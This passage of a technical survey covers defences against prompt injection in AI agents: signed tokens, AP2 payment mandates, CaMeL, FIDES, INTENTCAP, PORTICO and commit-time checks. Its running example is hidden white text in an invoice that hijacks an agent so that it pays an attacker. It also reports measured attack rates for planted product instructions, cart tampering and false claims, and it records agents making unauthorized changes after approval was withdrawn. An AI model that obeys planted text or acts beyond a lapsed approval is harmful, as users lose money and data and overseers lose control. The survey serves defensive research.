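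*SentinelAgent* (2026) stores the text together with a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Programs can measure how close two vectors are, but someone has to set the threshold for a match. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, had this difficulty when they used language-comparison software to match shopping carts with users' requests. If a user asks for a kind of product, no single product is very similar to the request, so a threshold strict enough to catch attacks also rejected many legitimate carts. Payments would probably be harder, since a fraudulent order can differ from the real one only in its account number.

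A program can check without error whether a label is on the list. But one label covers many operations, and these may include the fraudulent operation.

If a token has exact fields, a program can check that an order's payee matches the token's and that the amount is within the limit, without having to judge meaning. But the user has to supply the values or name a trusted source for them, and a request like "pay whatever I owe supplier A" contains no amount. Some effects also can't be fully described by fields. A token could allow the receipt to be sent only to the accountant's address, but no list of fields could define a proper covering message.

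### Agentic JWT and registered workflows

Goswami's Agentic JWT uses labels, but it tries to prevent the agent from choosing them freely. A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens. The developer registers each task in advance as a workflow, a set of steps in a permitted order. Suppose a company registers an invoice workflow with steps for finding the invoice, paying it and sending the receipt. The system then works as follows:

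1. The developer also registers each agent. The authorization server stores a checksum, a fingerprint computed from the agent's prompt template, tools and settings.
2. When the agent calls a service, a small library in the same program recomputes the checksum and requests a token for the current step.
3. The server compares the checksum with the stored one and confirms that the workflow allows this step at this point.
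4. The server issues a token that names the workflow, the step and the agents that led to it. The agent signs its request with its own key, and the service verifies both.

An agent can't skip a step or borrow another agent's permissions. For example, several agents patch vulnerable software together in the prototype. One only classifies packages, while another can change the code. With ordinary OAuth they might share one token, but in the prototype the classifier can't obtain a token for changing code, even though both agents run in the same program.

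In the invoice case, the white text arrives as data and leaves the prompt template, tools and settings unchanged, so the checksum still matches. Payment is also the correct next step after finding the invoice. The hijacked agent would therefore get its token, and the step's name doesn't limit whom it can pay. It could then use the receipt step to send mail to the attacker. Goswami includes a field for a step's context, and a developer could put the payee there, but the value would have to come from a source the attacker can't influence.

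Goswami recognizes part of this problem. A prompt template has gaps that the software fills while the agent runs, sometimes with the output of earlier tool calls, and legitimate values are hard to distinguish from injected instructions. The system tries to tell them apart, but Goswami writes that this still needs testing across a range of real situations. The paper reports that the prototype blocked every threat request and leaves the full results to a later publication. Goswami's June 2026 draft, *Secure Intent Protocol*, proposes the design to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards.

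"Intent" in this design means the developer's plan for a type of task, not what a particular user wants. Like an operator's fixed rules, the design suits agents that do repetitive work better than general assistants. The developer also has to register the agent again whenever its prompt or tools change.

### Signed mandates for payments

Exact fields suit payments well because a payee and a price are easy to write down. Industry has also taken the idea furthest in payments. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025, and PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. That number reflects interest but doesn't measure how many purchases use the protocol. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in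 standards.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on two signed records called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular items. A Payment Mandate shows the companies that handle the payment that the agent may pay for them. When the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

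1. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to a trusted surface, a screen that ordinary code controls without any language model.
3. The trusted surface shows the purchase to the user. If the user approves, for instance with a fingerprint, the surface signs both mandates. Each is tied to a hash of the merchant's checkout, so they can't be used for anything else.
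4. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with its own checkout and starts the payment. The payment processor confirms that the payment token belongs to that checkout.

A user who won't be there for the purchase signs open mandates instead. These contain the agent's public key and limits such as a budget and a list of allowed merchants. When the agent finds something that fits, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider then check the purchase against the user's limits, again in ordinary code. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish, and an example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* expires after an hour.

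The limits can be quite precise. In another example from the documentation, the user wants one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one particular pair of socks. Every item in the checkout has to match an item on the user's list, and every item on the list has to be filled. Red shoes with the socks would therefore pass, but red shoes alone or both pairs of shoes would fail.

AP2 began with card payments, so suppose that supplier A takes cards and offers the March invoice as an AP2 checkout. Once the user has signed the closed mandates, the hijacked agent can't change the payee or the amount, because the hash would no longer match. But it can present a checkout from the attacker instead and ask the user to sign it. The trusted surface would show the attacker's business name, which might be "Supplier A Billing", and the user would have to notice that this isn't supplier A.

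Open mandates could work better here. If the user signed them before the agent opened the PDF, and they allowed only supplier A and at most 1,200 euros, the credential provider would reject the attacker's checkout without asking anyone. The order matters because the agent also prepares the content of open mandates. An agent that is already hijacked could add the attacker to the list of allowed merchants, and the user might sign it.

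The specification forbids an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases, but a hijacked agent can ignore this rule, so the payment side must also track used mandates. Neither mandate protects the mailbox, which needs separate protection.

### Attacks that come before the signature

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested an earlier version of AP2, in which the user signed separate mandates for the intent, the cart and the payment. They built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran ten trials per condition, always asking it to find basketball shoes for outdoor use.

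In the first attack, a merchant hid an instruction in a product description, such as "always rank this product first". The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without the instruction. In six trials, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted. In the second attack, a malicious user asked for other customers' stored data. The agent disclosed some in two of ten trials and partly complied in three more.

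All the signatures remained valid because both attacks happened before there was anything to sign. But with only ten trials, a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, and a result of 20% with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 51%. The user also still had to approve the cart, so a product ranked first was not necessarily sold. The second attack assumes a dishonest user, so it isn't direct evidence about hijacking by planted text.

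In a September 2026 follow-up, Louck and colleagues tested attacks on the reference code for version 0.2. The user was honest, and every attack came from text that a merchant controlled.

One attack told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods. It worked in 90% of 50 scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model in AP2's sample agents. The lookup tool accepted any customer's email address the agent supplied. No mandate could prevent this, because the lookup happens before a cart exists. The remedy is to take the customer's identity from the login session, never from the agent. Google accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug and was working on a fix.

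Another attack altered the cart, for instance by adding an item or raising a price, and succeeded 56% of the time. Both rates come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the wording. The first-round rates were 32% and 14%. The researchers scored the carts themselves, so the 56% doesn't indicate how often a person would have looked at the altered cart and approved it.

The sample agent in these tests was the one for users who are present, and it leaves the limits in its mandates empty. The software accepts an empty list of limits as satisfied. The sample agent for absent users does set a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount, so the researchers applied those two limits to successful attacks on 27 models:

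| Result of the attack | Cases | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment goes to another account | 634 | The payee list rejected all |
| Price is higher than the one displayed | 534 | A maximum at the displayed price rejected all |
| Cart has an extra item but the same total | 597 | Neither limit rejected any |
| Agent picks a more expensive product | 567 | A tight maximum rejected all, but a generous one would not |

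The first row is essentially the invoice attack, and a correct list of payees stopped it every time. AP2's limit on items, which this comparison didn't include, should also catch an extra item if it appears as a separate line. So the protocol can block most of these results, but only if someone fills in the limits and the attacker can't influence them.

The last attack uses a false claim instead of an instruction. The merchant's text says that the cheaper product has been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. The attack succeeds if the agent then picks the expensive one, which happened in 73% of 90 scenarios with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 41% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 1% of the time with Claude Opus 5. Claude often avoided the error by checking with the merchant or declining to recommend an unfamiliar brand. Google's consumer assistant acted on the strongest version of the claim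 in all twelve trials where it read the sentence on a web page, but in none of the eight where somebody pasted the same sentence into the chat.

The resulting purchase is for a real product at its displayed price, and every signature and field is correct. Louck and colleagues built a defence that compares carts with what the merchant displayed. It rejected every type of altered cart but accepted all 68 purchases they tested from this attack. So they added a rule that the user must confirm any product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one, unless the user has set a budget that covers it.

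The rule necessarily flagged all 68 purchases, because each promoted product cost more. It also interrupted honest shopping in 16 of the 24 requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. It required confirmation for every request without a budget and for none of the eight with one. A merchant can still win the sale with a false claim by matching the price of the cheapest suitable product, because the rule checks only the price.

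## Who may choose the recipient, the amount and the destination?

If a token permits payments but doesn't specify a payee, an attacker who hijacks the agent only has to supply a different account number to redirect the money. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking. It accounts for 85 of the 609 AgentDojo attack cases used in the paper, so a defence that only checks which tool the agent calls can do well on that benchmark and still let money go to the wrong account.

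Exact fields, like those in AP2's mandates, would prevent this, but often nobody can fill them in beforehand. The user in the invoice case knows that supplier A has an account on file, but probably doesn't know its number. Software can still apply a rule about where the number comes from, such as "the payee must be one of the bank's saved payees". AGENTCAP's check on protected arguments is a rule of this kind. Enforcing it requires a record of where each value came from, and that record must survive when the agent copies the value, shortens it or combines it with others. Information-flow control means tracking data in this way and restricting where it can go.

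### A planner that never sees the invoice

Provenance is hard to track through a language model because anything in the prompt can affect anything the model writes. Once a model has read both the saved payee and the white text, no program can reliably tell which led it to write a given account number. Several designs therefore keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the task.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, proposed a simple design called the Dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads emails and web pages. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by names such as "$email-summary-1" and never receives their text.

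Planted text can't add a tool call to such a system, but it can still change an argument. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how researchers at Google DeepMind found this flaw. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document there. But the quarantined model looks up the address, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one.

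Google DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". It works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer.
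3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy for that tool. If a value comes from the wrong source, the interpreter can refuse the call or ask the user.

For the March invoice, the program might look like this:

```python
invoice = find_attachment(sender="Supplier A", month="March")
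number = ask_quarantined("What is the invoice number?", invoice)
payee = get_saved_payee("Supplier A")
receipt = send_money(to=payee, amount=1200, reference=number)
send_email(to=get_contact("accountant"), body=receipt)
```

The white text reaches only the quarantined model, in the second line. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection there can alter the value of a variable but can't send instructions back to the planner. The attacker could therefore put nonsense in the payment reference but couldn't change anything else in the payment.

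| Value | Where it came from | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The bank's saved payees | Yes |
| Amount | The user's request | Yes |
| Payment reference | The PDF, through the quarantined model | Yes, because a wrong reference does little harm |
| Recipient of the receipt | The user's address book | Yes |
| Payee, if the program had taken it from the PDF | The PDF, through the quarantined model | Only if the user approves |

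The last row matters because the privileged model may write an unsafe program. If the program gets the account number from the quarantined model, the tag shows that the number came from the PDF, and the payment is blocked.

CaMeL's developers call these tags "capabilities", but they are not capabilities in Hardy's or Miller's sense. A tag describes a value, and having the value doesn't give anyone access to anything.

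*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs that the tags add protection. In one example, an agent with access to private notes answers an email. With the plain two-model split, planted text can make the quarantined model quote the notes in its answer, and the agent sends them. With tags, any answer that draws on the notes counts as private, so the interpreter never sends it, whatever the quarantined model writes. The interpreter would also block a legitimate reply that used the notes.

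### What CaMeL costs

According to figures that CaMeL's developers reported and Narisetty and colleagues compiled, an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. With CaMeL, the agent used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Other researchers have measured a larger drop in performance. When Li, Cao and Xiao ran CaMeL with Qwen3-max in both roles, the share of tasks completed when not under attack fell from 66.3% to 43.1%. On the tasks they timed, CaMeL took almost 13 times as long as an unprotected agent. They were comparing CaMeL with their own system, but *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result. Of the ten defences it tested, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of five models.

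CaMeL's drawbacks depend largely on the privileged model, which has to write a correct program for data it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects them to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But better models won't remove the need for somebody to write the policies and keep them up to date, which CaMeL's developers also acknowledge as a drawback.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

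*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system from Microsoft. The agent works in the usual loop, choosing each tool call after seeing the result of the last one, so it doesn't need a complete program at the start. Every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

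If the agent computes z from x and y, then

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

and z is trusted only if both x and y are. For example, if Ann, Bea and Carl may read one document and Bea, Carl and Dan may read another, only Bea and Carl may read a summary of both.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, ask an isolated model a question about it, or open it. If the model opens it, the conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every tool call the model chooses afterwards.

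A policy can set different rules for different arguments of the same tool. For example, it might require the decision to send a message and the recipient to be trusted, but allow the text to come from a web search.

In the invoice case, the receipt's confidentiality label may not list the accountant as a reader, so a strict rule would stop the agent from sending it. One of Costa and colleagues' policies allows such a message if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it, and here the user asked for it. Security researchers call an authorized release of restricted data declassification. If the agent opened the PDF and then tried to forward the mailbox, the message would fail both tests, because the outside address isn't on the list of readers and the decision is untrusted.

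On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues found that no attack really succeeded when FIDES enforced its policies. The benchmark counted three successes, which they attribute to its scoring and to actions the policies deliberately allow. With OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES completed about 61% of tasks, averaged over the four environments. An ordinary agent completed 84% without policies and 44% under the same policies, so FIDES recovers some of the tasks lost to the policies by hiding untrusted data in variables.

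These tests don't show that FIDES would protect the payee. The policy for the payment tool checked whether the decision to pay was trusted, but ignored the labels on the arguments. If the isolated model had taken an account number from a bill, the payment would have gone through. FIDES can enforce a stricter policy, but it would then probably complete fewer banking tasks.

Correct labels do not guarantee a sensible decision either. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see amounts and dates, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. FIDES correctly allowed the change because nothing untrusted had influenced the decision.

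### One owner for each field

A source can be reliable on one matter and have no say in another. The bank's description of its payment tool is the right place to learn which arguments the tool takes, but it shouldn't determine whom the user pays. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, build their system, INTENTCAP, on this distinction. It divides everything the agent reads among four sources, and each field of a permission belongs to exactly one of them:

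- **User intent** supplies the goal, the selected objects, the permitted destinations and any approvals. In the invoice case, these include supplier A, 1,200 euros and the accountant.
- **Workflow instructions** supply the procedure, such as finding the invoice before paying it.
- **Tool schemas** supply the tools' names, the arguments they accept and the scope of the credentials they use.
- **The runtime environment** supplies observed values, such as the invoice number in the PDF.

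Before the agent acts, a language model proposes a lease, which is a short-lived permission for one operation with specific arguments, a budget and an expiry time. For a field that belongs to the user, the model must point to the words in the request from which it copied the value. A deterministic checker confirms that the words are there and that the lease stays within what the user authorized. A lease can narrow the user's authority, for example by choosing one of two permitted destinations, but can't extend it to a third. When an agent delegates part of a task, the sub-agent's lease must be narrower than the agent's. The design assumes that an attacker may completely control the model, which can only make proposals.

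If the white text leads the model to propose a payment to the attacker's account, the checker finds no such account in the request and refuses. But the request doesn't contain supplier A's account number either. The agent uses a tool to read that number from the bank's list of saved payees, so it belongs to the runtime environment. The payment to supplier A would work if the bank's tool accepted a saved payee's name instead of an account number. Otherwise, the user would have to authorize the list as a way of choosing the account, which Zheng and colleagues appear to allow when they mention "user-authorized selectors".

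INTENTCAP can also prevent accidents that involve no attacker. In Zheng and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named GitHub repository. The agent might mistake a table heading for the repository's name and try to post the report in the wrong place. The checker would refuse the post because text from the PDFs isn't allowed to determine the repository.

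Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from AgentDojo and three other benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. It also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in another set. They then merged the four sources that can fill a field, so that the checker could no longer distinguish them. It wrongly accepted 3,593 (94%) of the 3,823 events it should have refused. When they merged only two sources at a time, it wrongly accepted 43% to 50%.

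The size of the effect shows how heavily the checker relies on correct labels, though a rule about sources can be expected to fail without information about them. Zheng and colleagues ran no adaptive attacks and no end-to-end attacks, in which a live agent reads planted text and tries to act on it, so they don't know how often an attacker could cause a label to be wrong.

### Text that the user pastes

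All these systems treat the user's own words as trusted. Suppose the user opens the March invoice, selects all the text, and pastes it into the chat with a request to pay it. The selection can include the lines of white text, which the user can't see. The attacker's instructions then arrive as part of the user's message, and CaMeL's privileged model reads them before it writes the program.

Narisetty and colleagues argue that the designers of every system they surveyed say too little about how to assign these first labels, and that deployments will fail at this step. They also point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgot to label it.

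Under INTENTCAP, pasted documents can supply content but can't fill fields that carry authority, such as a destination. A user who pastes an email with the accountant's new address would have to enter the address separately, which is a small inconvenience. To apply this rule, the software first has to recognize which part of the message the user pasted.

### A payee who appears only in the invoice

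If supplier A is new, the bank has no account on file for it, and the right number appears only in the PDF. The agent's plan is to read the invoice and pay whichever account it lists. By altering that number, the attacker can choose the payee without changing the plan.

Provenance can't show whether the number is correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a case in which a quarantined model extracts an email address from a message that also contains an injection. The attack fails and the agent writes to the right person, but the address keeps its untrusted label because the label records only where the address came from. A strict policy would refuse the legitimate payment to supplier A for the same reason.

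Somebody has to endorse the number before the payment can go through. Endorsement means letting less trusted data influence a protected decision under a rule that permits it. Several methods of endorsement exist, and they protect against different attackers.

The company could keep a register of suppliers and accept the account number on an invoice only if it is in the register. The invoice then has no real influence on who gets paid. This works well if an employee confirmed the number with the supplier by phone, but badly if the employee copied it from an earlier fake invoice.

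The user could approve the account number instead. In the original attack, the visible part of the invoice shows supplier A's real account and the white text gives another, so a careful user would notice that the number on the approval screen doesn't match the visible one. But if the whole invoice is forged, the two numbers match, and the user has nothing else to check them against.

ToolFence lets the user's request specify where a value must come from. For "pay the amount I gave you to the recipient in this bill", its rules require the recipient to come from the output of the tool that read the bill, so an account number planted in some other email fails the check. But if the attacker's account number is in the bill's PDF and the tool returns the PDF as one block of text, the check would accept either number. ToolFence hinders the agent much less than CaMeL does. With Qwen3-max, it completed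 64.3% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 66.3% for the unprotected agent, and took 1.63 times as long.

### Short answers from untrusted text

FIDES can also endorse an answer because of its form. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to look up a Paris hotel and book it for given dates if its rating is above 4. The reviews are untrusted, but the agent needs only a yes or a no from them. If the software restricts the isolated model to those two answers, a planted review can still make the agent book a badly rated hotel or book nothing, but it can't change the hotel or the dates, which come from the user.

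The idea extends to longer lists. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a choice among 40 saved payees carries at most about 5.3 bits. An attacker who controls that choice can't spell out a new account number, but can send supplier A's money to supplier B. Zhou and Zhang's case of the one-word approval for a confidential draft shows that the harm depends on the options. Costa and colleagues left this restriction on answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so their results don't measure how well it works.

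### Tasks that consist of following a document

Strict separation works best when the agent can know the steps in advance. Costa and colleagues define this precisely. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the data the agent will read is d. The task is data-independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection covers every possible d, so that at least one sequence works whatever the data turns out to be. The sequence can refer to a value it hasn't seen by a variable's name. Paying a bill is therefore data-independent, even if the payee is in the bill. "Do the tasks in my manager's email" is data-dependent, because different emails require different actions.

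By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, about 43% of its team-chat tasks and 44% of its banking tasks are data-dependent, which comes to 20 of the 97 tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) says that only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan along the way. The counts differ, probably because a program can include both outcomes of a condition, such as one about a hotel's rating, before anyone knows which will apply.

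Agents are also most vulnerable when the user leaves the choice of action to a document. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had specified. A standard attack on an unprotected GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the document determined the action, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% in the two groups where the user had named the action.

All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require replanning. They cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a web page's instruction to log in first. Without protection, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed between 52% and 60% of the tasks. With CaMeL, they completed none, and no attack succeeded. With Progent, whose rules can change during a task, they completed between 7% and 25%.

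The zero is partly due to the test design. Li, Wen and colleagues chose tasks that no fixed program could handle, and they told the agents not to ask for the user's confirmation, the usual way to get past a refusal. Newer models would write better programs, but they still couldn't write steps that appear only in a document they aren't allowed to read.

Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks an agent can do securely. Asking the user to approve each step makes the tasks possible again, but it brings back the prompts that people stop reading.

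FIDES offers a partial solution. The isolated model reads the manager's email and picks from a list of permitted actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. Planted text can make the model pick the wrong action but can't add new actions to the list. But forwarding an email requires a recipient, and if the address appears only in the manager's email, someone still has to endorse it.

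## When should a permission end?

A permission needs an end as well as a scope, because a payment can go to the right account for the right amount and still be wrong because of its timing. For example, the assistant might already have paid the March invoice, or the user might cancel the payment while the order is still on its way to the bank.

Most credentials expire at a fixed time. The macaroon in the invoice example expired at 15:30, and AGENTCAP's tokens last 30 seconds. Expiry is simple to enforce because the service only needs a clock, and it works well against a thief who finds an old token. It does much less against a hijacked agent, which can order a payment seconds after reading the white text. Very short lifetimes also interrupt legitimate work whenever a service is slow to respond or the user is slow to approve something.

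A limit on the number of uses works better for payments, because the user knows that one invoice needs one payment. It works poorly for reading messages, since nobody knows how many the agent will open before it finds the invoice.

A permission can also end with the stage of the task that required it. Once the agent finds the invoice, for example, it no longer needs to search the mailbox. This fits the task more closely than a time limit does, but somebody has to divide the task into stages, and software outside the model has to recognize when each one is over.

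### Ending permissions by stage

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a reference monitor for coding agents that works this way. The title refers to a permission that stays available after the reason for granting it has gone.

Before the agent starts, somebody writes a task contract. It lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what else it may request, which events end those extra permissions, and what is always off limits. In the paper's main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout to a file called src/api.py and carry the change through to src/serialization.py:

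1. The agent starts with access to src/api.py and its test file, and permission to run those tests.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses because the contract forbids it.
3. It requests access to src/serialization.py. The contract has a rule for this, so PORTICO creates handles, references that each work for one file, one kind of operation and the current grant. Nothing happens to the file yet.
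4. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO revokes the handles and removes them from the options it shows the model.
6. The agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO rejects the call before it has any effect.

The handles are capabilities in Hardy's and Miller's sense, so remembering the file's name after step 5 doesn't give the agent access.

PORTICO accepts the test result in step 5 because it ran the tests itself. It also accepts events from the software that manages the workflow and decisions by an authenticated person. If the model writes that a subgoal is complete, or that it needs more time, PORTICO logs the text and ignores it. Only a new trusted event can reopen a closed grant, so the model can't reopen one by repeating its request. Without these rules, a hijacked agent could keep a permission open by reporting that the work wasn't finished.

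In the invoice case, a contract could let the agent search mail at first, pay supplier A once it has opened the invoice, and write to the accountant once the bank confirms the payment. The bank's confirmation would also end the permission to pay, so a hijacked agent couldn't pay supplier A again. But the white text hijacks the agent early, and the attacker can wait for the payment stage, so the contract must still fix the payee. Revoking access to the mailbox doesn't remove messages from the model's prompt, so the agent's message to the accountant could still include anything it has already read.

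### What the PORTICO tests found

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a second version of PORTICO that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after its permission should have ended. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, and the version without revocation allowed them all. Both versions completed all ten tasks. In six scripted cases where the agent tried to write through an old handle, PORTICO executed none of the forbidden writes and the other version executed all six. Six more cases with a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, gave the same result for file changes, version-control changes and network access.

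These samples are small, and a system that never revokes a permission could hardly have produced a different result. The tests confirm that PORTICO's revocation works, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission without being prompted.

Revocation also makes some tasks fail. On real Python projects, agents completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model with PORTICO, and all 42 when each grant lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a permission too early or offered no trusted way to renew it, and some models didn't ask for a new grant. In a larger set of artificial tasks, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permitted tools. An agent that can never go beyond its initial permissions is safe but completes few tasks; when Santos-Grueiro removed the option to request more, the completion rate fell to 21%.

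PORTICO enforces a contract that a person writes by hand, so if the contract permits the wrong file, PORTICO does too. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one for the same task. It is also unclear whether hiding unavailable options from the model reduces forbidden attempts. In one set of tests, agents made 67 forbidden attempts with PORTICO and 84 when they could see every option, but in a smaller check the counts were 48 and 39.

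### Checking at the last moment

PORTICO checks a call before passing it to the tool, so if a permission ends while the call is on its way, the tool may still carry it out. Suppose the user approves the March payment at 10:00, learns at 10:02 that the invoice is a fake, and withdraws the approval. The order reaches the bank at 10:03. The account has enough money and the payee's details haven't changed, so the bank pays.

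Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization to close this gap. The commit point is the last moment at which a service can still withhold an effect, such as just before the bank records a transfer. The service has to check the evidence at that point, in the same indivisible step as the change itself, so that nothing can alter in between. There are five kinds of evidence:

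| Evidence | What the service checks | For the March invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers exactly this effect | The user approved this payment and hasn't withdrawn the approval |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | Supplier A's account on file is the one the user approved |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps are complete | The accounting service has confirmed the invoice |
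| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | The payee, amount and reference are the same |
| Eligibility | This line of work may still act | The user hasn't cancelled the task |

A policy can leave out premises, dependencies or eligibility if they don't matter for a given effect, but it always requires a grant and a binding.

The pieces of evidence for an effect must also belong together. Santos-Grueiro calls a full set a justification, and uses a customer-service ticket to show how a system can assemble a false one from true facts. Approval 3 covers a change to the ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8. Somebody gives approval 4 for the new version and later withdraws it, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

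| | Is the approval live? | Is its ticket version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A program that checks separately for a live approval and a current version will find both and make the change, even though no live approval covers version 8. Nobody forged anything, and each fact the program used was true.

If J stands for a justification and k for a kind of evidence, the faulty program checks that

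∀k ∃J: J's evidence of kind k is valid,

whereas the correct check is

∃J ∀k: J's evidence of kind k is valid.

To enforce this, every signed piece of evidence names the justification it belongs to, and the service rejects evidence combined from different justifications. One complete justification is enough. If a second manager had also approved the change at version 8 and not withdrawn the approval, the service could go ahead despite the two invalid justifications.

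Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a proof checker, that every accepted justification then contains a live approval given at the current version. The proof assumes that the services supplying the evidence are honest, that no two justifications share an identifier, and that the policy requires a premise. It covers a mathematical model, not the actual system's Python code. The mixing error appears only in cases Santos-Grueiro constructed, and no known product failure involved it.

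### Approvals that did not cover what ran

Simpler mismatches between approval and execution are well documented. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about flaws that developers had since fixed in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent program OpenClaw.

In 12 of the 17 advisories, the approval never covered what the product did, even though nothing changed between the approval and the action. Cursor, for example, asked users to approve a command without showing all its arguments. Claude Code could load the latest code from a branch instead of the exact version of a plugin that the user had approved. In the other five, the approval still applied after something changed. OpenClaw, for instance, would run an approved script after somebody had rewritten it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and the selection left out several types of flaw, so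 these numbers don't show how common such failures are.

LangChain's approval step has a similar gap. It displays a proposed call, waits for a person to approve it, and runs it without rechecking outside conditions. In 23 test runs, something relevant changed during the wait, and LangChain then made 28 unauthorized writes. CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation of commit-time authorization, refused all 28 in matched runs.

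An approval can become invalid without any outside change. All five models in the study sometimes proposed two updates to the same ticket in one message. Both updates had approval for version 7, but the first moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer had valid approval. LangChain made the second update anyway. Whether this matters depends on the ticket. Tying approval to the whole ticket is strict, and in other runs CommitGate refused writes because a field unrelated to the task had changed.

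### Telling the agent that approval has gone

A simpler remedy would be to tell the agent when its approval is no longer valid. Santos-Grueiro tested this on 18 office-style tasks. The prompt allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent had begun, the approval's owner withdrew it or changed something it depended on. Depending on the test, the agent got no signal, got a notice with the result of its preparation step, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The service did not check authorization, so the outcome depended on the agent's behaviour.

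The table shows how many of the 36 runs in each setting completed the task through an unauthorized change. Anthropic's service refused some of Claude Fable 5's requests, so that model's figures cover fewer runs.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
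| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only when the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12.

The high numbers without a signal are partly unavoidable, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to discover that the situation had changed. In the other 14, its ordinary reading tools would have revealed this, but even careful models often didn't check again before acting. GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorized change in 8 of those 14 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9 and Gemma in 13.

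None of these agents was hijacked. An attacker controlling an agent would ignore the notice, so notices only prevent accidents. A check by the service also limits what an attacker can do.

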